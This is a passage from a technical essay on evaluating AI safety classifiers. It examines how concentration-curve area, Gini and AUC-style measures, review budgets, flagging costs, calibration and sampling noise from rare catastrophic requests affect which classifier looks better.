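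A scores higher than B on DCG, logAUC, AUTOC and the exponential measure when they use harm values, but lower when they use labels. Giving more weight to the top of the ranking can't make up for missing severities, because the 1,000 lesser requests together still outweigh the single catastrophic one. With labels, A leads only on capture at 0.1 percent and the partial area up to 1 percent, and its lead there comes from one harmful request in 1,001. A team would probably dismiss a difference that small as luck. To identify A as the better classifier with any confidence, the company needs both harm values and weights that reflect its budget.

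### Few beneficiaries or many

Yadlowsky and colleagues used simulations to study when logarithmic weights are better than linear ones. In each simulation, a perfect rule ranked 400 people from the greatest benefit to the least. Everyone benefited to some degree in the first version, half did in the second, and only a tenth did in the third. The average benefit was the same in all three, so the versions differed only in how concentrated the benefit was. They ran each version 10,000 times and rescaled the two sets of weights to have the same variance, to make the comparison fair.

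Linear weights could give a clearer signal when more than about half the people benefited, and logarithmic weights did better when a tenth or fewer benefited. Under this set-up, if p is the share of people who benefit, the expected score is 0.5 − ln p for AUTOC and √12·(1/2 − p/3) for the rescaled Qini coefficient.

| Share who benefit | AUTOC | Rescaled Qini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.58 |
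| 50% | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| 0.1% | 7.41 | 1.73 |

The last row applies the formulas to the rate of harmful requests in the running example, which is outside the cases simulated. The Qini coefficient has almost stopped rising by that row, because linear weights barely distinguish the top 0.1 percent from the top 10 percent. Yadlowsky and colleagues advise researchers to use logarithmic weights if they expect only a small subset of people to benefit, and linear weights if they expect widespread and substantial benefit.

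Their advice is about detecting whether a ranking is better than random. Most safety classifiers would easily pass that test on any of these measures, and choosing between two imperfect classifiers is a different problem. The simulations used a perfect ranking, so there were no errors for the two measures to weight differently. The results support giving more weight to the top of the ranking when harm is rare, but they don't show that the better of two classifiers for a particular budget would have the higher AUTOC.

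Real model comparisons suggest that the choice of measure often matters. In *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, Panagopoulos (2026) compared models that predict who will benefit from a treatment. On two of three collections of partly simulated data, the average benefit in the top 20 percent, the Qini score and AUTOC each ranked a different model first. On the third, the first two agreed but AUTOC didn't. Across 111 datasets, the rankings these measures produced had an average Kendall's tau of 0.355, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. At that level, two measures rank about two-thirds of model pairs in the same order. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since 100 of the datasets had only 747 people each, but a team shouldn't assume that these measures are interchangeable.

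### The case for equal weights

The plain area has some advantages over these alternatives, most obviously when budgets change. In the example, the company's review budget fell from 1 percent of requests to 0.1 percent because its traffic grew, though it lost no reviewers. The company might later buy an automated second check that can handle 6 percent of requests and sends the most worrying ones to people. At a budget of 6 percent, B passes all the harm to the second check while A passes on only 60 percent, so B would be the better first stage if the second check is any good. The area is higher for B, which is the right ranking for a company that can check 5 to 10 percent of its traffic automatically but the wrong one for a company that relies on people alone.

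A fixed cutoff is also arbitrary, and it ignores how items are ranked on either side of it. Truchon and Bayly make this criticism of the enrichment factor, which is the share of active compounds found above a cutoff divided by the share a random order would find. If classifier B moved the worst request from rank 20,000 to rank 1,001, it would still capture none of the harm in 1,000 reviews, although one more review would find 60 percent of it. Chemists often address this by reporting two measures. *Molecular function-guided unsupervised similarity-based enrichment for low-data virtual screening*, for example, gives the enrichment factor at 1 percent alongside BEDROC, which depends less on the exact cutoff.

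However, each of the smoother measures has a parameter that someone must choose. A developer who picks α, the logarithm base or the largest budget after seeing the results can pick the value that makes its own classifier look best. The plain area involves no such choice once the harm values are fixed. A team that prefers top weights can get the same protection by writing down its range of budgets before the test.

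The area also has the advantage of being less noisy than top-weighted measures, which depend on fewer cases. This advantage is smaller in the million-request example, because one request accounts for 60 percent of the weight in the area too.

Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, warns of a saturation effect that matters for safety tests, which often contain a far larger share of harmful requests than real traffic does. If half the requests in a test set are harmful and all are equally bad, even a perfect classifier can capture only 2 percent of the harm when the budget allows reviewing 1 percent of requests, because harmful requests fill the budget. Nicholls solves this by setting the cutoff according to the share of inactive compounds that a method lets through. Karne did the same by setting seven classifiers to flag 1 percent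 of harmless prompts. Harmless requests make up nearly all real traffic, so flagging 1 percent of them uses roughly a 1 percent review budget, and the result doesn't depend on how many harmful requests the test set contains.

All these measures assume that the company does one thing to each flagged request, and that a larger budget only adds requests to the flagged set. Gilster and Tang show that this fails when treatments come in levels and the lower level must come first. Suppose an automated check has to come before human review, and each uses one unit of budget. For request X, the check would prevent 1 unit of harm and the review another 5. For request Y, the figures are 2 and 3. With one unit of budget, the company should check Y. With two, it should spend both on X, which prevents 6 units of harm, and leave Y alone. No single order of requests is best at both budgets, so a company with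 such a pipeline has to compare how much harm whole policies would prevent at the budgets it expects.

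## Does the area reflect the unequal costs of misses and false alarms?

The area reflects how much worse one miss is than another, because it measures harm instead of counting cases, but it doesn't reflect how bad a false alarm is. To account for that, we have to return to the company's decision about how many requests to flag.

### What flagging is worth

Suppose flagging a request costs c, in the same units as harm, and prevents all of the request's harm. The cost covers the reviewer's time and the annoyance to a user whose request is delayed or refused. If H is the total harm on a list of n requests and C is the concentration curve, flagging a share b of the list gives

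net benefit = H·C(b) − c·n·b.

The company should keep flagging as long as the next request is expected to carry more than c in harm. On the graph, each request moves the curve 1/n to the right, and its rise is the request's share of the total harm. The slope at any point is therefore the harm expected from the requests at that place, divided by the mean harm per request. Net benefit peaks where

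slope of C = c / (H/n).

An imperfect classifier's curve can reach this slope at several points, for example if the classifier ranks a block of harmless requests ahead of some dangerous ones. The company then has to compare the net benefit at each of these points with that of flagging nothing and flagging everything.

The area contains neither c nor H, so it can't show how much to flag, or whether to flag anything. Two classifiers with the same area can also differ greatly in value. Suppose 100,000 requests carry 10,000 units of harm. Classifier E puts 60 percent of the harm in its first 1,000 requests and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99,000. Classifier F spreads all the harm evenly over its first 41,000 requests. In both rankings, the average unit of harm is 20.5 percent of the way down the list, so both areas are 0.795.

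| Cost of a flag | Best number to flag with E | Net benefit of E | Best number to flag with F | Net benefit of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 41,000 | 9,590 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 5,900 | 41,000 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a flag costs 1 unit, E is worth 5,000 units a day and F is worth nothing, because the requests at the top of F's list carry only 0.24 units each. If a flag costs 0.01 units, F is better. The two are equally valuable when a flag costs exactly the average harm per request. If the total harm fell to 1,000 units while a flag still cost 1, the company should stop using E as well, although E's area would still be 0.795.

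### Hand's objection to AUC

The statistician David Hand made a related complaint about AUC. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, considers a classifier that separates two classes, here harmful and harmless requests, where the user doesn't yet know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Let w be the weight of a miss and 1 − w the weight of a false alarm, and let p be the share of requests that are harmful. At a given threshold, the loss is

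w·p·(share of harmful requests missed) + (1 − w)·(1 − p)·(share of harmless requests flagged).

For each w, one threshold makes this loss as small as possible. A user who is unsure about w can average the smallest losses over the values that seem plausible. Hand shows that AUC is such an average in disguise. If we pick the thresholds by drawing scores at random from the classifier's own output, and give each threshold the w for which it is best, the average loss is

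2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC).

The scores differ from classifier to classifier, and so do the values of w they imply. Comparing two classifiers by AUC therefore means assuming that a miss is, say, 50 times as bad as a false alarm for one and 500 times as bad for the other, even though how bad a miss is depends on the harm, not on the classifier. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres and then comparing the numbers.

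The objection matters only when the two classifiers' curves cross. Hand expects this in most real comparisons, since developers tend to compare classifiers of similar quality. He cites a study in which one classifier dominated the others on only one of ten datasets.

### The same problem with graded harm

Delong and Wüthrich extend Hand's result from yes-or-no outcomes to amounts, the case that matters for the area. They look at calibrated predictors, for which the concentration curve is the same as the Lorenz curve of the scores, so the Gini coefficient of the scores is 2·area − 1.

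One standard formula for the Gini coefficient can be read as a net benefit. It subtracts one randomly drawn score from another, counts negative differences as zero, averages the results, and divides by the mean score. Suppose a company uses a calibrated classifier and each flag costs c. The company does best by flagging every request with a score above c, and it gains the score minus c on each, on average. The coefficient is therefore the company's best net benefit, as a share of the total harm, averaged over flagging costs drawn at random from the classifier's own scores.

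Classifiers E and F show this effect, assuming both are calibrated. E gives 99 percent of requests a score of 0.04. At a flagging cost of 0.04, its net benefit is 5,960, and 99 percent of that is 5,900. F gives 59 percent of requests a score of 0. At a flagging cost of zero, its net benefit is 10,000, and 59 percent of that is also 5,900. The remaining scores add nothing for either classifier because they are the highest it gives. The areas are equal only because E is judged almost entirely at a flagging cost of 0.04 and F largely at a cost of zero.

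When harm is rare, a calibrated safety classifier has to give nearly all requests scores close to zero. The area then mostly reflects how useful the classifier would be if flags cost almost nothing, which isn't true for a company that pays people to read flagged requests.

Delong and Wüthrich's theorem expresses this in terms of loss functions. A loss function is consistent for estimating averages if its expected value is lowest when the score equals the true average given the available information. Squared error is the best-known example. Every such function is a weighted sum of simpler losses, one for each possible threshold θ. If a flag costs θ, a company might flag every request that scores above θ. The simple loss at θ is the net benefit the company gives up by doing this, compared with knowing each request's harm value exactly. Choosing a consistent loss function therefore means choosing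 how much weight to give each flagging cost. Squared error weights them all equally.

The theorem splits the Gini coefficient into two parts, both divided by the mean. The first is how much the predictor improves on giving every case the same score, under a loss weighted by the distribution of the predictor's own scores. The second is half the average distance between the scores and their mean. That distance is not a consistent loss, and the weights in the first part change with the predictor, so the coefficient can't be written as one fixed loss for all predictors.

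Delong and Wüthrich construct an example with two calibrated predictors whose scores both average 10. One predictor's scores start at 7.5 and have a very long upper tail, while the other's start at 5 and have a shorter tail. The long-tailed predictor has the lower Gini coefficient, 0.21 against 0.26, but its scores have the higher variance, 335 against 43. For calibrated predictors, a larger variance means a smaller expected squared error, so the predictor with the lower Gini coefficient is the better one by squared error.

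If these were risk scores, we could work out the best net benefit per request at different flagging costs:

| Cost of a flag | Long-tailed predictor | Short-tailed predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.71 | 1.91 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The long-tailed predictor is better whenever a flag costs more than about 12, only slightly above the mean. Only this predictor singles out the extreme cases, but it ranks second by Gini coefficient.

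They also show that when the curves cross once, as they do here, and the predictor that is better at the high end has the larger variance, that predictor has the lower expected loss under every consistent loss function whose weights don't fall as θ rises. For these functions, the variance, unlike the Gini coefficient, is enough to identify the better predictor. This is one reason they advise choosing between predictors by a consistent loss.

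Squared error gives a flagging cost of 1,000 the same weight as a flagging cost of 1, which no company needs. A company that knows roughly what range its flagging cost falls in can put all the weight on that range, and the resulting loss is still consistent.

### What speaks for the area

When weights depend on the predictor, a bad predictor can score better than a perfect one. Delong and Wüthrich give an example in which the squared error of each prediction is weighted by the prediction's rank. A perfect predictor has an expected loss of 4/3, while one that ranks the cases in exactly the reverse order has an expected loss of 5/6. The reversed predictor has the lower loss because the largest outcomes are also the noisiest, and it gives them the least weight.

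The Gini coefficient can't fail in this way, because by Wüthrich's theorem no calibrated classifier has a higher Gini coefficient than the one whose scores are the expected harms. But companies only choose between imperfect classifiers, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the better of two imperfect classifiers has the larger area.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied directly to Hand in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They point out that his result depends on the user always picking the best threshold for the costs at hand. They consider this optimistic, since users may not know how to find that threshold, and the best one on test data may not be the best on new data. Suppose instead that the user sets the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen request, regardless of the costs, and that all values of w are equally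 likely. This amounts to flagging a random share of the list, so the expected loss is the one given in the previous section for random budgets.

This average depends on the classifier only through its AUC, so AUC is coherent. But the average assumes that the user often chooses bad thresholds, so even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 when half the requests are harmful.

Two more papers from 2011 let the threshold depend on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Technical Note* (2011) sets the share of cases flagged equal to the weight of a miss, w, and finds that the expected loss is again a linear function of AUC. This rule makes some sense when the classes are balanced, but it is strange when harm is rare. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, w is 0.999, and the company would have to flag 99.9 percent of its traffic.

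*Threshold Choice Methods* compares a naive Bayes model with an AUC of 0.79 and a decision tree with an AUC of 0.67. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the tree has the lower expected loss, at 0.375 compared with 0.51. When the costs determine the share of cases flagged, the naive Bayes model has the lower expected loss, at 0.188 compared with 0.248. The model with the higher AUC is therefore better under only one of these rules, and we can't say which model is better until we know how the user will set the threshold.

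Hand's own paper gives the formula for the area with yes-or-no labels, as the average share of true cases found when every share of a population is equally likely to be selected for screening. Hand and his critics therefore both accept the area as an average over random budgets. They disagree about whether AUC gives any information about costs when people choose thresholds sensibly.

### A fixed review budget

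The reply doesn't apply to the company with 1,000 reviews a day. The company sets its threshold by the share flagged, but that share is always the same. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, accuracy at the cut-off is the measure that matches a fixed share, while AUC matches a share that varies over the whole range.

We can see why by putting a fixed share b into Hand's loss. Every flagged request is either harmful or a false alarm, so the share of false alarms is b minus the share of harmful requests found. The loss becomes

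w·p + (1 − w)·b − (harmful requests found, as a share of all requests).

The classifier affects only the last term, which doesn't contain w. The classifier that finds more harmful requests within the budget is therefore better, whether a miss is ten times or ten thousand times as bad as a false alarm. The same is true with graded harm. The cost c·n·b is identical for both classifiers, so their net benefits differ by H times the difference in capture.

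So at a fixed budget, the unequal costs don't affect which classifier to choose, and there is no need to average over them. In the million-request example, A captures 60 percent of the harm and B captures none, so A is better at every cost ratio, even though B scores better on area.

Costs matter again when the company sets its review budget, but the area doesn't show whether that budget is too small or too large. If the budget runs out while the slope of the curve is still above c/(H/n), another review would prevent more harm than it costs. With classifier E and only 500 reviews a day, the next request carries 6 units of harm on average, so at a cost of 1 unit each additional review gains 5. After 1,000 reviews the next request carries 0.04 units, so hiring more reviewers would lose money.

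### When the scores themselves set the threshold

A company without a fixed number of reviews can use the simpler rule of flagging every request that scores above c. It then needs scores at the right level, which the area doesn't measure. Brauer and Wüthrich showed that the area depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose classifier F's scores are all ten times too high, which leaves the area at 0.795, and each flag costs 1 unit. The first 41,000 requests each have a score of 2.4, so the company flags them all. Flagging them costs 41,000 units and prevents 10,000 units of harm, a net loss of 31,000 units compared with flagging nothing.

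Actuaries check the level of their scores with the area between the curves (ABC), which is the area between the concentration curve and the Lorenz curve of the scores themselves. The two curves coincide if the scores are calibrated, so a gap suggests miscalibration. But both curves show shares of a total, so multiplying every score by ten changes neither. Delong and Wüthrich assume that the average score equals the average outcome, which a company would have to check separately.

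The ABC can also be zero for scores that are badly off, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In another example from Delong and Wüthrich, the true averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One predictor pulls them all slightly towards the middle. The other is too high at both ends and too low in between. Both keep the right order, so both have the same concentration curve. The ABC is 0.017 for the first predictor and 0 for the other, yet the other has about three times the mean squared calibration error, 0.0025 against 0.0008. (The paper prints 0.0049 for the larger figure, but its formula gives half of that.)

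Delong and Wüthrich propose squaring the gap before adding it up. The squared version is zero only when the predictor is calibrated, which makes it a better test. It still ranks these two predictors in the wrong order, at 0.00033 and 0.00025. They prefer to measure miscalibration as the part of a consistent loss that would disappear after replacing each score with the true average for that score.

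### Measures that include the costs

If the company knows c, it can calculate each classifier's net benefit on test data and choose the classifier with the higher value. It has to pick the threshold on separate data, because the best threshold for one sample will look better on that sample than in use.

More often it knows only a range. Hand's replacement for AUC, the H measure, averages a classifier's smallest loss at each value of w, weighted by a distribution that is the same for every classifier. He recommends choosing this distribution from knowledge of the problem. For people who can't, he suggests a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which is symmetric and peaks where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

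Hand's default distribution is a poor fit for rare and serious harm. If the company thinks a miss is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, w lies between 0.990 and 0.9999, and the default puts only 0.03 percent of its weight on that range. For cases where misses are the more serious error, Hand suggests a distribution with parameters 4 and 2, which puts about 0.1 percent there. A company using the H measure would need to supply its own distribution.

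Cost curves, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed, handle this range better. As Flach and colleagues describe them, the horizontal axis combines the costs with how common each class is:

skew = w·p / (w·p + (1 − w)(1 − p)).

The vertical axis shows the loss. Each threshold gives a straight line that starts at the share of harmless requests flagged and ends at the share of harmful requests missed. A classifier's cost curve follows the lowest of its lines at each point, and comparing curves shows which classifier is better at which costs. If one request in a thousand is harmful, cost ratios of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 correspond to skews of 0.09, 0.50 and 0.91, so the company's range covers about four-fifths of the horizontal axis.

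Flach and colleagues show that the H measure is a variation on the area under this curve. They regard Hand's choice of w and a beta distribution as no better justified than the original choice of skew and a uniform distribution. When harmful requests are rare, the choice of axis makes a large practical difference, and skew is the better choice.

Medical researchers often use decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit instead of loss. To calculate net benefit, they multiply the number of false alarms by an exchange rate and subtract the result from the number of true cases found. The exchange rate comes from the probability of disease at which a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating. If that probability is 1 in 101, one missed case is as bad as 100 unnecessary treatments. The plot shows net benefit for a range of such probabilities, alongside the net benefit of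 treating everyone and of treating no one.

Suppose 100 of the company's 100,000 requests are harmful, and its classifier flags 1,000 requests, 60 of them harmful. The table shows the net benefit, counting each harmful request caught as 1.

| A miss is as bad as | Flag the 1,000 | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 50.6 | −899 | 0 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 59.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
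| 10,000 false alarms | 59.9 | 90.0 | 0 |

In the last row, refusing every request would be better than relying on these 1,000 flags. A company that weighs misses this heavily should flag far more than 1 percent of its traffic or consider whether to offer the service at all. Comparing areas would not show the company that it faces this choice.

Decision curves subtract a penalty only for false alarms, while the net benefit formula at the start of this section subtracts one for every flag. With yes-or-no labels, both versions rank classifiers in the same order if the cost of a flag equals the indifference probability. For graded harm, the equivalent of a decision curve plots the best net benefit against the cost of a flag, as in the tables above.

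### When some flags cost more than others

All of this assumes that every flag has the same consequences. A reviewer may need one minute for a short prompt and half an hour for the record of a long agent task, and blocking a hospital's request may do more damage than blocking a joke. The ordered Lorenz curve, an insurance tool developed by Edward Frees and co-authors, can handle such differences. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook by a group of actuaries, describes it.

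To test whether a new model could improve on its current premiums, an insurer divides the model's score for each customer by that customer's premium and sorts customers by this ratio, lowest first. The horizontal axis shows the share of all premiums instead of the share of customers, and the vertical axis shows the share of losses. In the textbook's worked example, the first customer pays 32 percent of the premiums and accounts for 24 percent of the losses. A curve far below the diagonal means that the new model distinguishes customers who pay too much from those who pay too little.

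The textbook also simulates losses in 25 states with different levels of risk. The existing premium is the same in every state, and the new scores are the averages for each state. The Gini index, which is twice the area between the ordered curve and the diagonal, is 0.187 on new data, with a standard error of 0.004. The new scores therefore capture real differences between states that the flat premium does not reflect.

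We can adapt the curve to requests by replacing the premium with the cost of flagging. The company sorts requests by expected harm per unit of cost, highest first, and plots the share of harm found against the share of total flagging cost. Suppose an agent's record has an expected harm of 12 and takes 30 minutes to review, while each of 30 short prompts has an expected harm of 2 and takes one minute. The record comes first in a ranking by expected harm, but ranking by expected harm per minute puts the prompts first, and half an hour spent on them prevents 60 units of expected harm instead of 12.

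Unlike the case weights discussed earlier, which should affect only how the curve is drawn, the cost here should also affect the sorting. The company wants to spend its reviewers' time where it prevents the most harm.

The area under the adapted curve still can't show whether flagging is worthwhile. If every review took ten times as long, the order, the shares of cost and the area would all stay the same. If K is the cost of flagging every request on the list, the company should stop flagging where the slope of the adapted curve falls to K/H, and it needs both totals to find that point.

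## How far can the area be trusted on a test set dominated by a few requests?

The area is worth using because a few requests may carry most of the harm, but that concentration also makes it unstable. The area averages the requests' positions in the classifier's ranking, weighted by harm value. If one request has 60 percent of the weight, the area mostly reflects where the classifier ranked that request, however many others the team labelled.

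Removing the request with a harm value of 60 from the ten-request list leaves nine requests and 40 units of harm.

| | All ten requests | Without the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the perfect order | 0.875 | 0.847 |
| Area for A | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Area for B | 0.785 | 0.60 |
| Gini score for A | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Gini score for B | 0.76 | 0.28 |

A's score hardly changes, but B's drops closer to the score of a random order than to that of a perfect one. Most of B's score came from a single request, and a reader cannot tell this from B's area on the full list.

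On a long list, removing a request that holds a share s of the harm changes the area by

s/(1 − s) · (area − w),

where w is the request's rank weight, or 1 minus its relative place in the order. A request therefore has a large influence if it holds much of the harm and the classifier puts it far from the average place.

Survey statisticians measure how much information remains in an unequally weighted sample by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) use this formula to monitor daily samples at the image-sharing company Pinterest. With harm values as the weights, the five harmful requests on the short list carry as much information as 2.4 equally harmful ones. The 1,001 harmful requests in the million-request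 example carry only as much as 2.8.

### A test set without a catastrophe

Suppose a team draws 1,000 test requests from a pool in which one request in a thousand is catastrophic, with a harm value of 15. Each test set also contains ten ordinary harmful requests with a harm value of 1. As in the million-request example, classifier A ranks catastrophic requests at the top and ordinary harmful ones about 10 percent of the way down. Classifier B ranks catastrophic requests about 2 percent of the way down and ordinary harmful ones about 5 percent.

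| Catastrophic requests drawn | Chance | Area for A | Area for B | Capture at 1% for A | Capture at 1% for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.960 | 0.968 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.975 | 0.973 | 75% | 0% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 82% | 0% |

Which classifier looks better depends on how many catastrophic requests the test set happens to contain. More than a third of these test sets contain none, and B then looks clearly better. Capture at the budget doesn't help correct this impression because it is zero for both classifiers. About a quarter contain two or more, and A then has the larger area.

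A team needs to sample about 3/p requests to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one catastrophic request, where p is the fraction of requests that are catastrophic. That is about 3,000 requests at the rate here of one in a thousand, and about 3 million if the rate is one in a million.

### Bias in the Gini coefficient and in the area

Most of the theory concerns the Gini coefficient, which depends on the harm values, not the classifier. *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient* (Deltas, 2003) shows that the coefficient tends to be too low in small samples from three common income distributions, and argues that the bias is far more general. It also argues that this bias has led to mistaken beliefs about trends in industry concentration.

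Davidson (2008), in *Reliable Inference for the Gini Index*, estimates the bias as about −G/n, where G is the true coefficient and n the sample size. He corrects it by multiplying the estimate by n/(n − 1). For the ten requests, this turns 0.75 into 0.83, which equals the ratio Gini defined in 1914. *Mind the Income Gap* (2021) adds a correction for small weighted samples. Deltas warns that the bias left after adjustment can be upward or downward, and *Bias in Gini coefficient estimation for gamma mixture populations* (2025) reports an upward bias for one family of distributions.

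These corrections are tiny for a list of 1,000 requests, and they don't remove the underestimate that heavy tails cause. Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo (2017), in *Gini estimation under infinite variance*, simulated a Pareto distribution with *a* = 1.1, for which the true coefficient is 0.833. Even with the n/(n − 1) correction, the average estimate was 0.711 with 1,000 observations, 0.775 with 100,000 and 0.802 with 10 million. A team that compared a small and a large test set from the same heavy-tailed traffic would wrongly conclude that harm was more unequal in the large one.

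Fontanari and colleagues also prove how slowly the estimates settle. If *a* is between 1 and 2, the typical error of a Pareto sample shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(a − 1)/a).

Halving the estimate's error takes 4 times as much data when the variance is finite, 8 times as much when the tail exponent *a* is 1.5, and about 2,000 times as much when *a* is 1.1. In a simulation, the average bias fell faster than this, but halving it still took roughly 100 times as much data.

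A classifier's area is also an average weighted by harm values, so it too converges slowly unless the classifier ranks extreme requests much like the others. A sample that lacks the largest values understates the Gini coefficient, which is always calculated with those values ranked first, but it can understate or overstate a classifier's area because the classifier may rank them anywhere.

In the example above, A ranks catastrophic requests better than ordinary ones, and its average area over all possible draws is 0.943, below the true 0.960. Another classifier might put ordinary harmful requests 5 percent of the way down the ranking and catastrophic ones 30 percent of the way down, perhaps because users disguise them. Its true area is 0.80, but its average over all draws is 0.84, and it scores 0.95 on every test set without a catastrophe. On average, the test therefore overrates a classifier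 that ranks catastrophic requests poorly, which is the kind it is most important to reject.

Fontanari and colleagues recommend estimating *a* and calculating the coefficient as 1/(2a − 1). In one of their comparisons, with *a* at 1.2, the ordinary estimate needed at least 80 million observations to be as reliable as this method was with 100. The method works only if the tail follows the assumed curve. It also can't correct the area, because a curve fitted to harm values contains no information about where a classifier would rank the missing requests.

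### Confidence intervals

Yadlowsky and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for rank-weighted measures, including the Qini coefficient, which equals the average harm value times (area − 1/2). In a large enough sample, the error of the estimate is roughly normal and shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To estimate the spread of this error, they repeatedly draw a random half of the test cases without replacement, recompute the measure on each half, and take the standard deviation of the results. The 95 percent interval is the original estimate plus or minus 1.96 of these standard deviations. Dividing by the average harm value to get the area adds some error.

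The theorem applies to a fixed classifier, so the team can't use the same requests to train and test it. The variation in harm among requests with the same inputs must also be bounded, and the average harm at each score must have slightly more than a finite variance. Harm values with a Pareto tail can break these conditions if *a* is 2 or less. A severity scale with a top grade satisfies them, but the theorem doesn't give a sufficient sample size.

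If a test set has exactly one catastrophic request, half of the half-samples contain it and give A an area of about 0.975, while the other half give 0.90. The resulting interval runs from about 0.89 to 1.03, although no area can exceed 1. If the test set has no catastrophic request, neither does any half-sample. The interval is then narrow and centred on 0.90, and it excludes the true value of 0.960, so a narrow interval may mean only that the test set is missing the worst cases.

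Davidson measured how often bootstrap intervals contain the true Gini coefficient, using samples of 100. The 95 percent intervals contained it 94 percent of the time for a light-tailed distribution and 89 percent of the time for a Pareto distribution with *a* = 2. He concludes that no reasonable inference is possible when *a* is 2 or less.

In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) combine Rank Graduation Accuracy with measures of robustness and explainability. They redraw the test cases with replacement and recompute all three measures on each new sample. In simulations with 100 to 800 cases, their 95 percent intervals for the combined score contained the true value 94 to 97 percent of the time. When they redrew the cases separately for each measure, the intervals did so anywhere from 80 to almost 100 percent of the time.

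They applied the method to German loan data and to simulated checks on an AI agent's actions. On 300 loan cases, Rank Graduation Accuracy had a standard error of about 0.03 for one model, which is equivalent to about 0.06 for the Gini score. The uncertainty is this large even though the loan outcomes are yes or no, so no single case dominates. The good coverage doesn't show that the method would work when a single case does dominate.

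### Comparing classifiers on the same requests

Two classifiers tested on the same requests share much of their sampling error. When Sokolov and colleagues scored two models on the same loan cases, the correlation between the combined scores was 0.71. If two areas had equal standard errors and that correlation, measuring them on the same requests rather than on separate samples would nearly halve the standard error of the difference.

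Overlapping confidence intervals can hide a significant difference when the two estimates are correlated. Davidson compared inequality in consumption across 133 countries in 1970 and 1985. The two intervals overlapped, but the difference was significant once he accounted for the correlation between the years.

When most requests are harmless, we can approximate the standard error of the difference between two areas by

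√Σ sᵢ²(dᵢ − D)²,

where sᵢ is a request's share of the harm, dᵢ the difference between the rank weights that the two classifiers give it, and D the difference in area. In the million-request example, D is 0.008 and the standard error is 0.017. It would be 0.025 with separate test sets of the same kind. The paired comparison is cheap, since the team needs only one set of labels, but it doesn't settle the matter here because one request still supplies nearly all the uncertainty.

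### Which requests to label

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, calculate how many random cases a team has to label to estimate recall, the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches. If recall is R, the share of harmful requests is p and the target standard error is e, the number is

R(1 − R) / (p·e²).

Estimating a recall of 80 percent with a standard error of 4 points takes 100,000 labels when one request in a thousand is harmful. Estimating an accuracy of 80 percent with the same standard error takes only 100. Capture at a budget is recall weighted by harm value, so it needs even more labels when some harmful requests have a higher harm value than others.

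Labelling only the requests that a classifier scores highly can overstate its area. Classifier E from the previous section finds 6,000 of 10,000 units of harm in its first 1,000 requests out of 100,000. If a team labels only those 1,000 and assumes that the rest are harmless, E appears to capture 100 percent of the harm instead of 60 percent, and its area appears to be at least 0.99 instead of 0.795. Reusing an old classifier's labels also favours it over a new one, because harmful requests that only the new one finds are unlabelled and count as false alarms.

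A stratified sample avoids this by including some requests from every part of the list. The team could label E's top 1,000 and a random 1,000 of the other 99,000, counting each of the random ones 99 times. This works well if the remaining 4,000 units are spread thinly. But if they consist of 40 requests with 100 units each, two samples in three contain none of them, and E again appears to capture all the harm. A sample that contains one of them counts it as 9,900 units, which makes E's capture appear to be 38 percent. The estimate of the total harm is right on average over many samples, but the team's single sample can be far off.

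At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues make an item's chance of being labeled rise smoothly with its views and risk score, and add a small constant to keep every item eligible. They then weight each labeled item by the inverse of its chance. Over a year of daily samples in three policy areas, this sampling method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

In one simulation, sampling requests with probability proportional to their risk scores narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the proportional one, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample then had very large weights. A team worried about missed catastrophes should therefore not favor high-scoring requests too strongly when sampling.

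Marchant and Rubinstein go further and update the sampling probabilities as labels arrive. Their method suits measures that are ratios of averages, such as recall. The area is also such a ratio, because every request's place in the ranking is known before anyone labels it. However, their theory applies only if harm values have an upper limit. The most useful requests to label are those whose possible harm is large and whose place is far from average. These include low-scoring requests that might be catastrophic, which a review of flagged requests would miss.

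### Wrong labels and influential requests

Changing a single label can change which classifier has the larger area. In the ten-request example, classifier A has the larger area, but if a reviewer gives the second-worst request a harm value of 10 instead of 20, classifier B leads by 0.81 to 0.79. This label has a large effect because A ranks the request first and B ranks it fifth.

The labeller's false alarms can also distort the area. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if one request in a thousand is harmful, and a labeller wrongly marks one harmless request in a thousand, about half of the requests it marks are harmless. If all harm values are equal and the wrongly marked requests are scattered at random through the classifier's ranking, a classifier with a true area of 0.95 will score only about 0.73. If the classifier makes the same errors as the labeller, it will rank those requests near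 the top, which can make it look better than it is.

Harm values based on the chance of a harmful answer add more noise, although Angell and colleagues can use altered models to estimate a chance of 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples.

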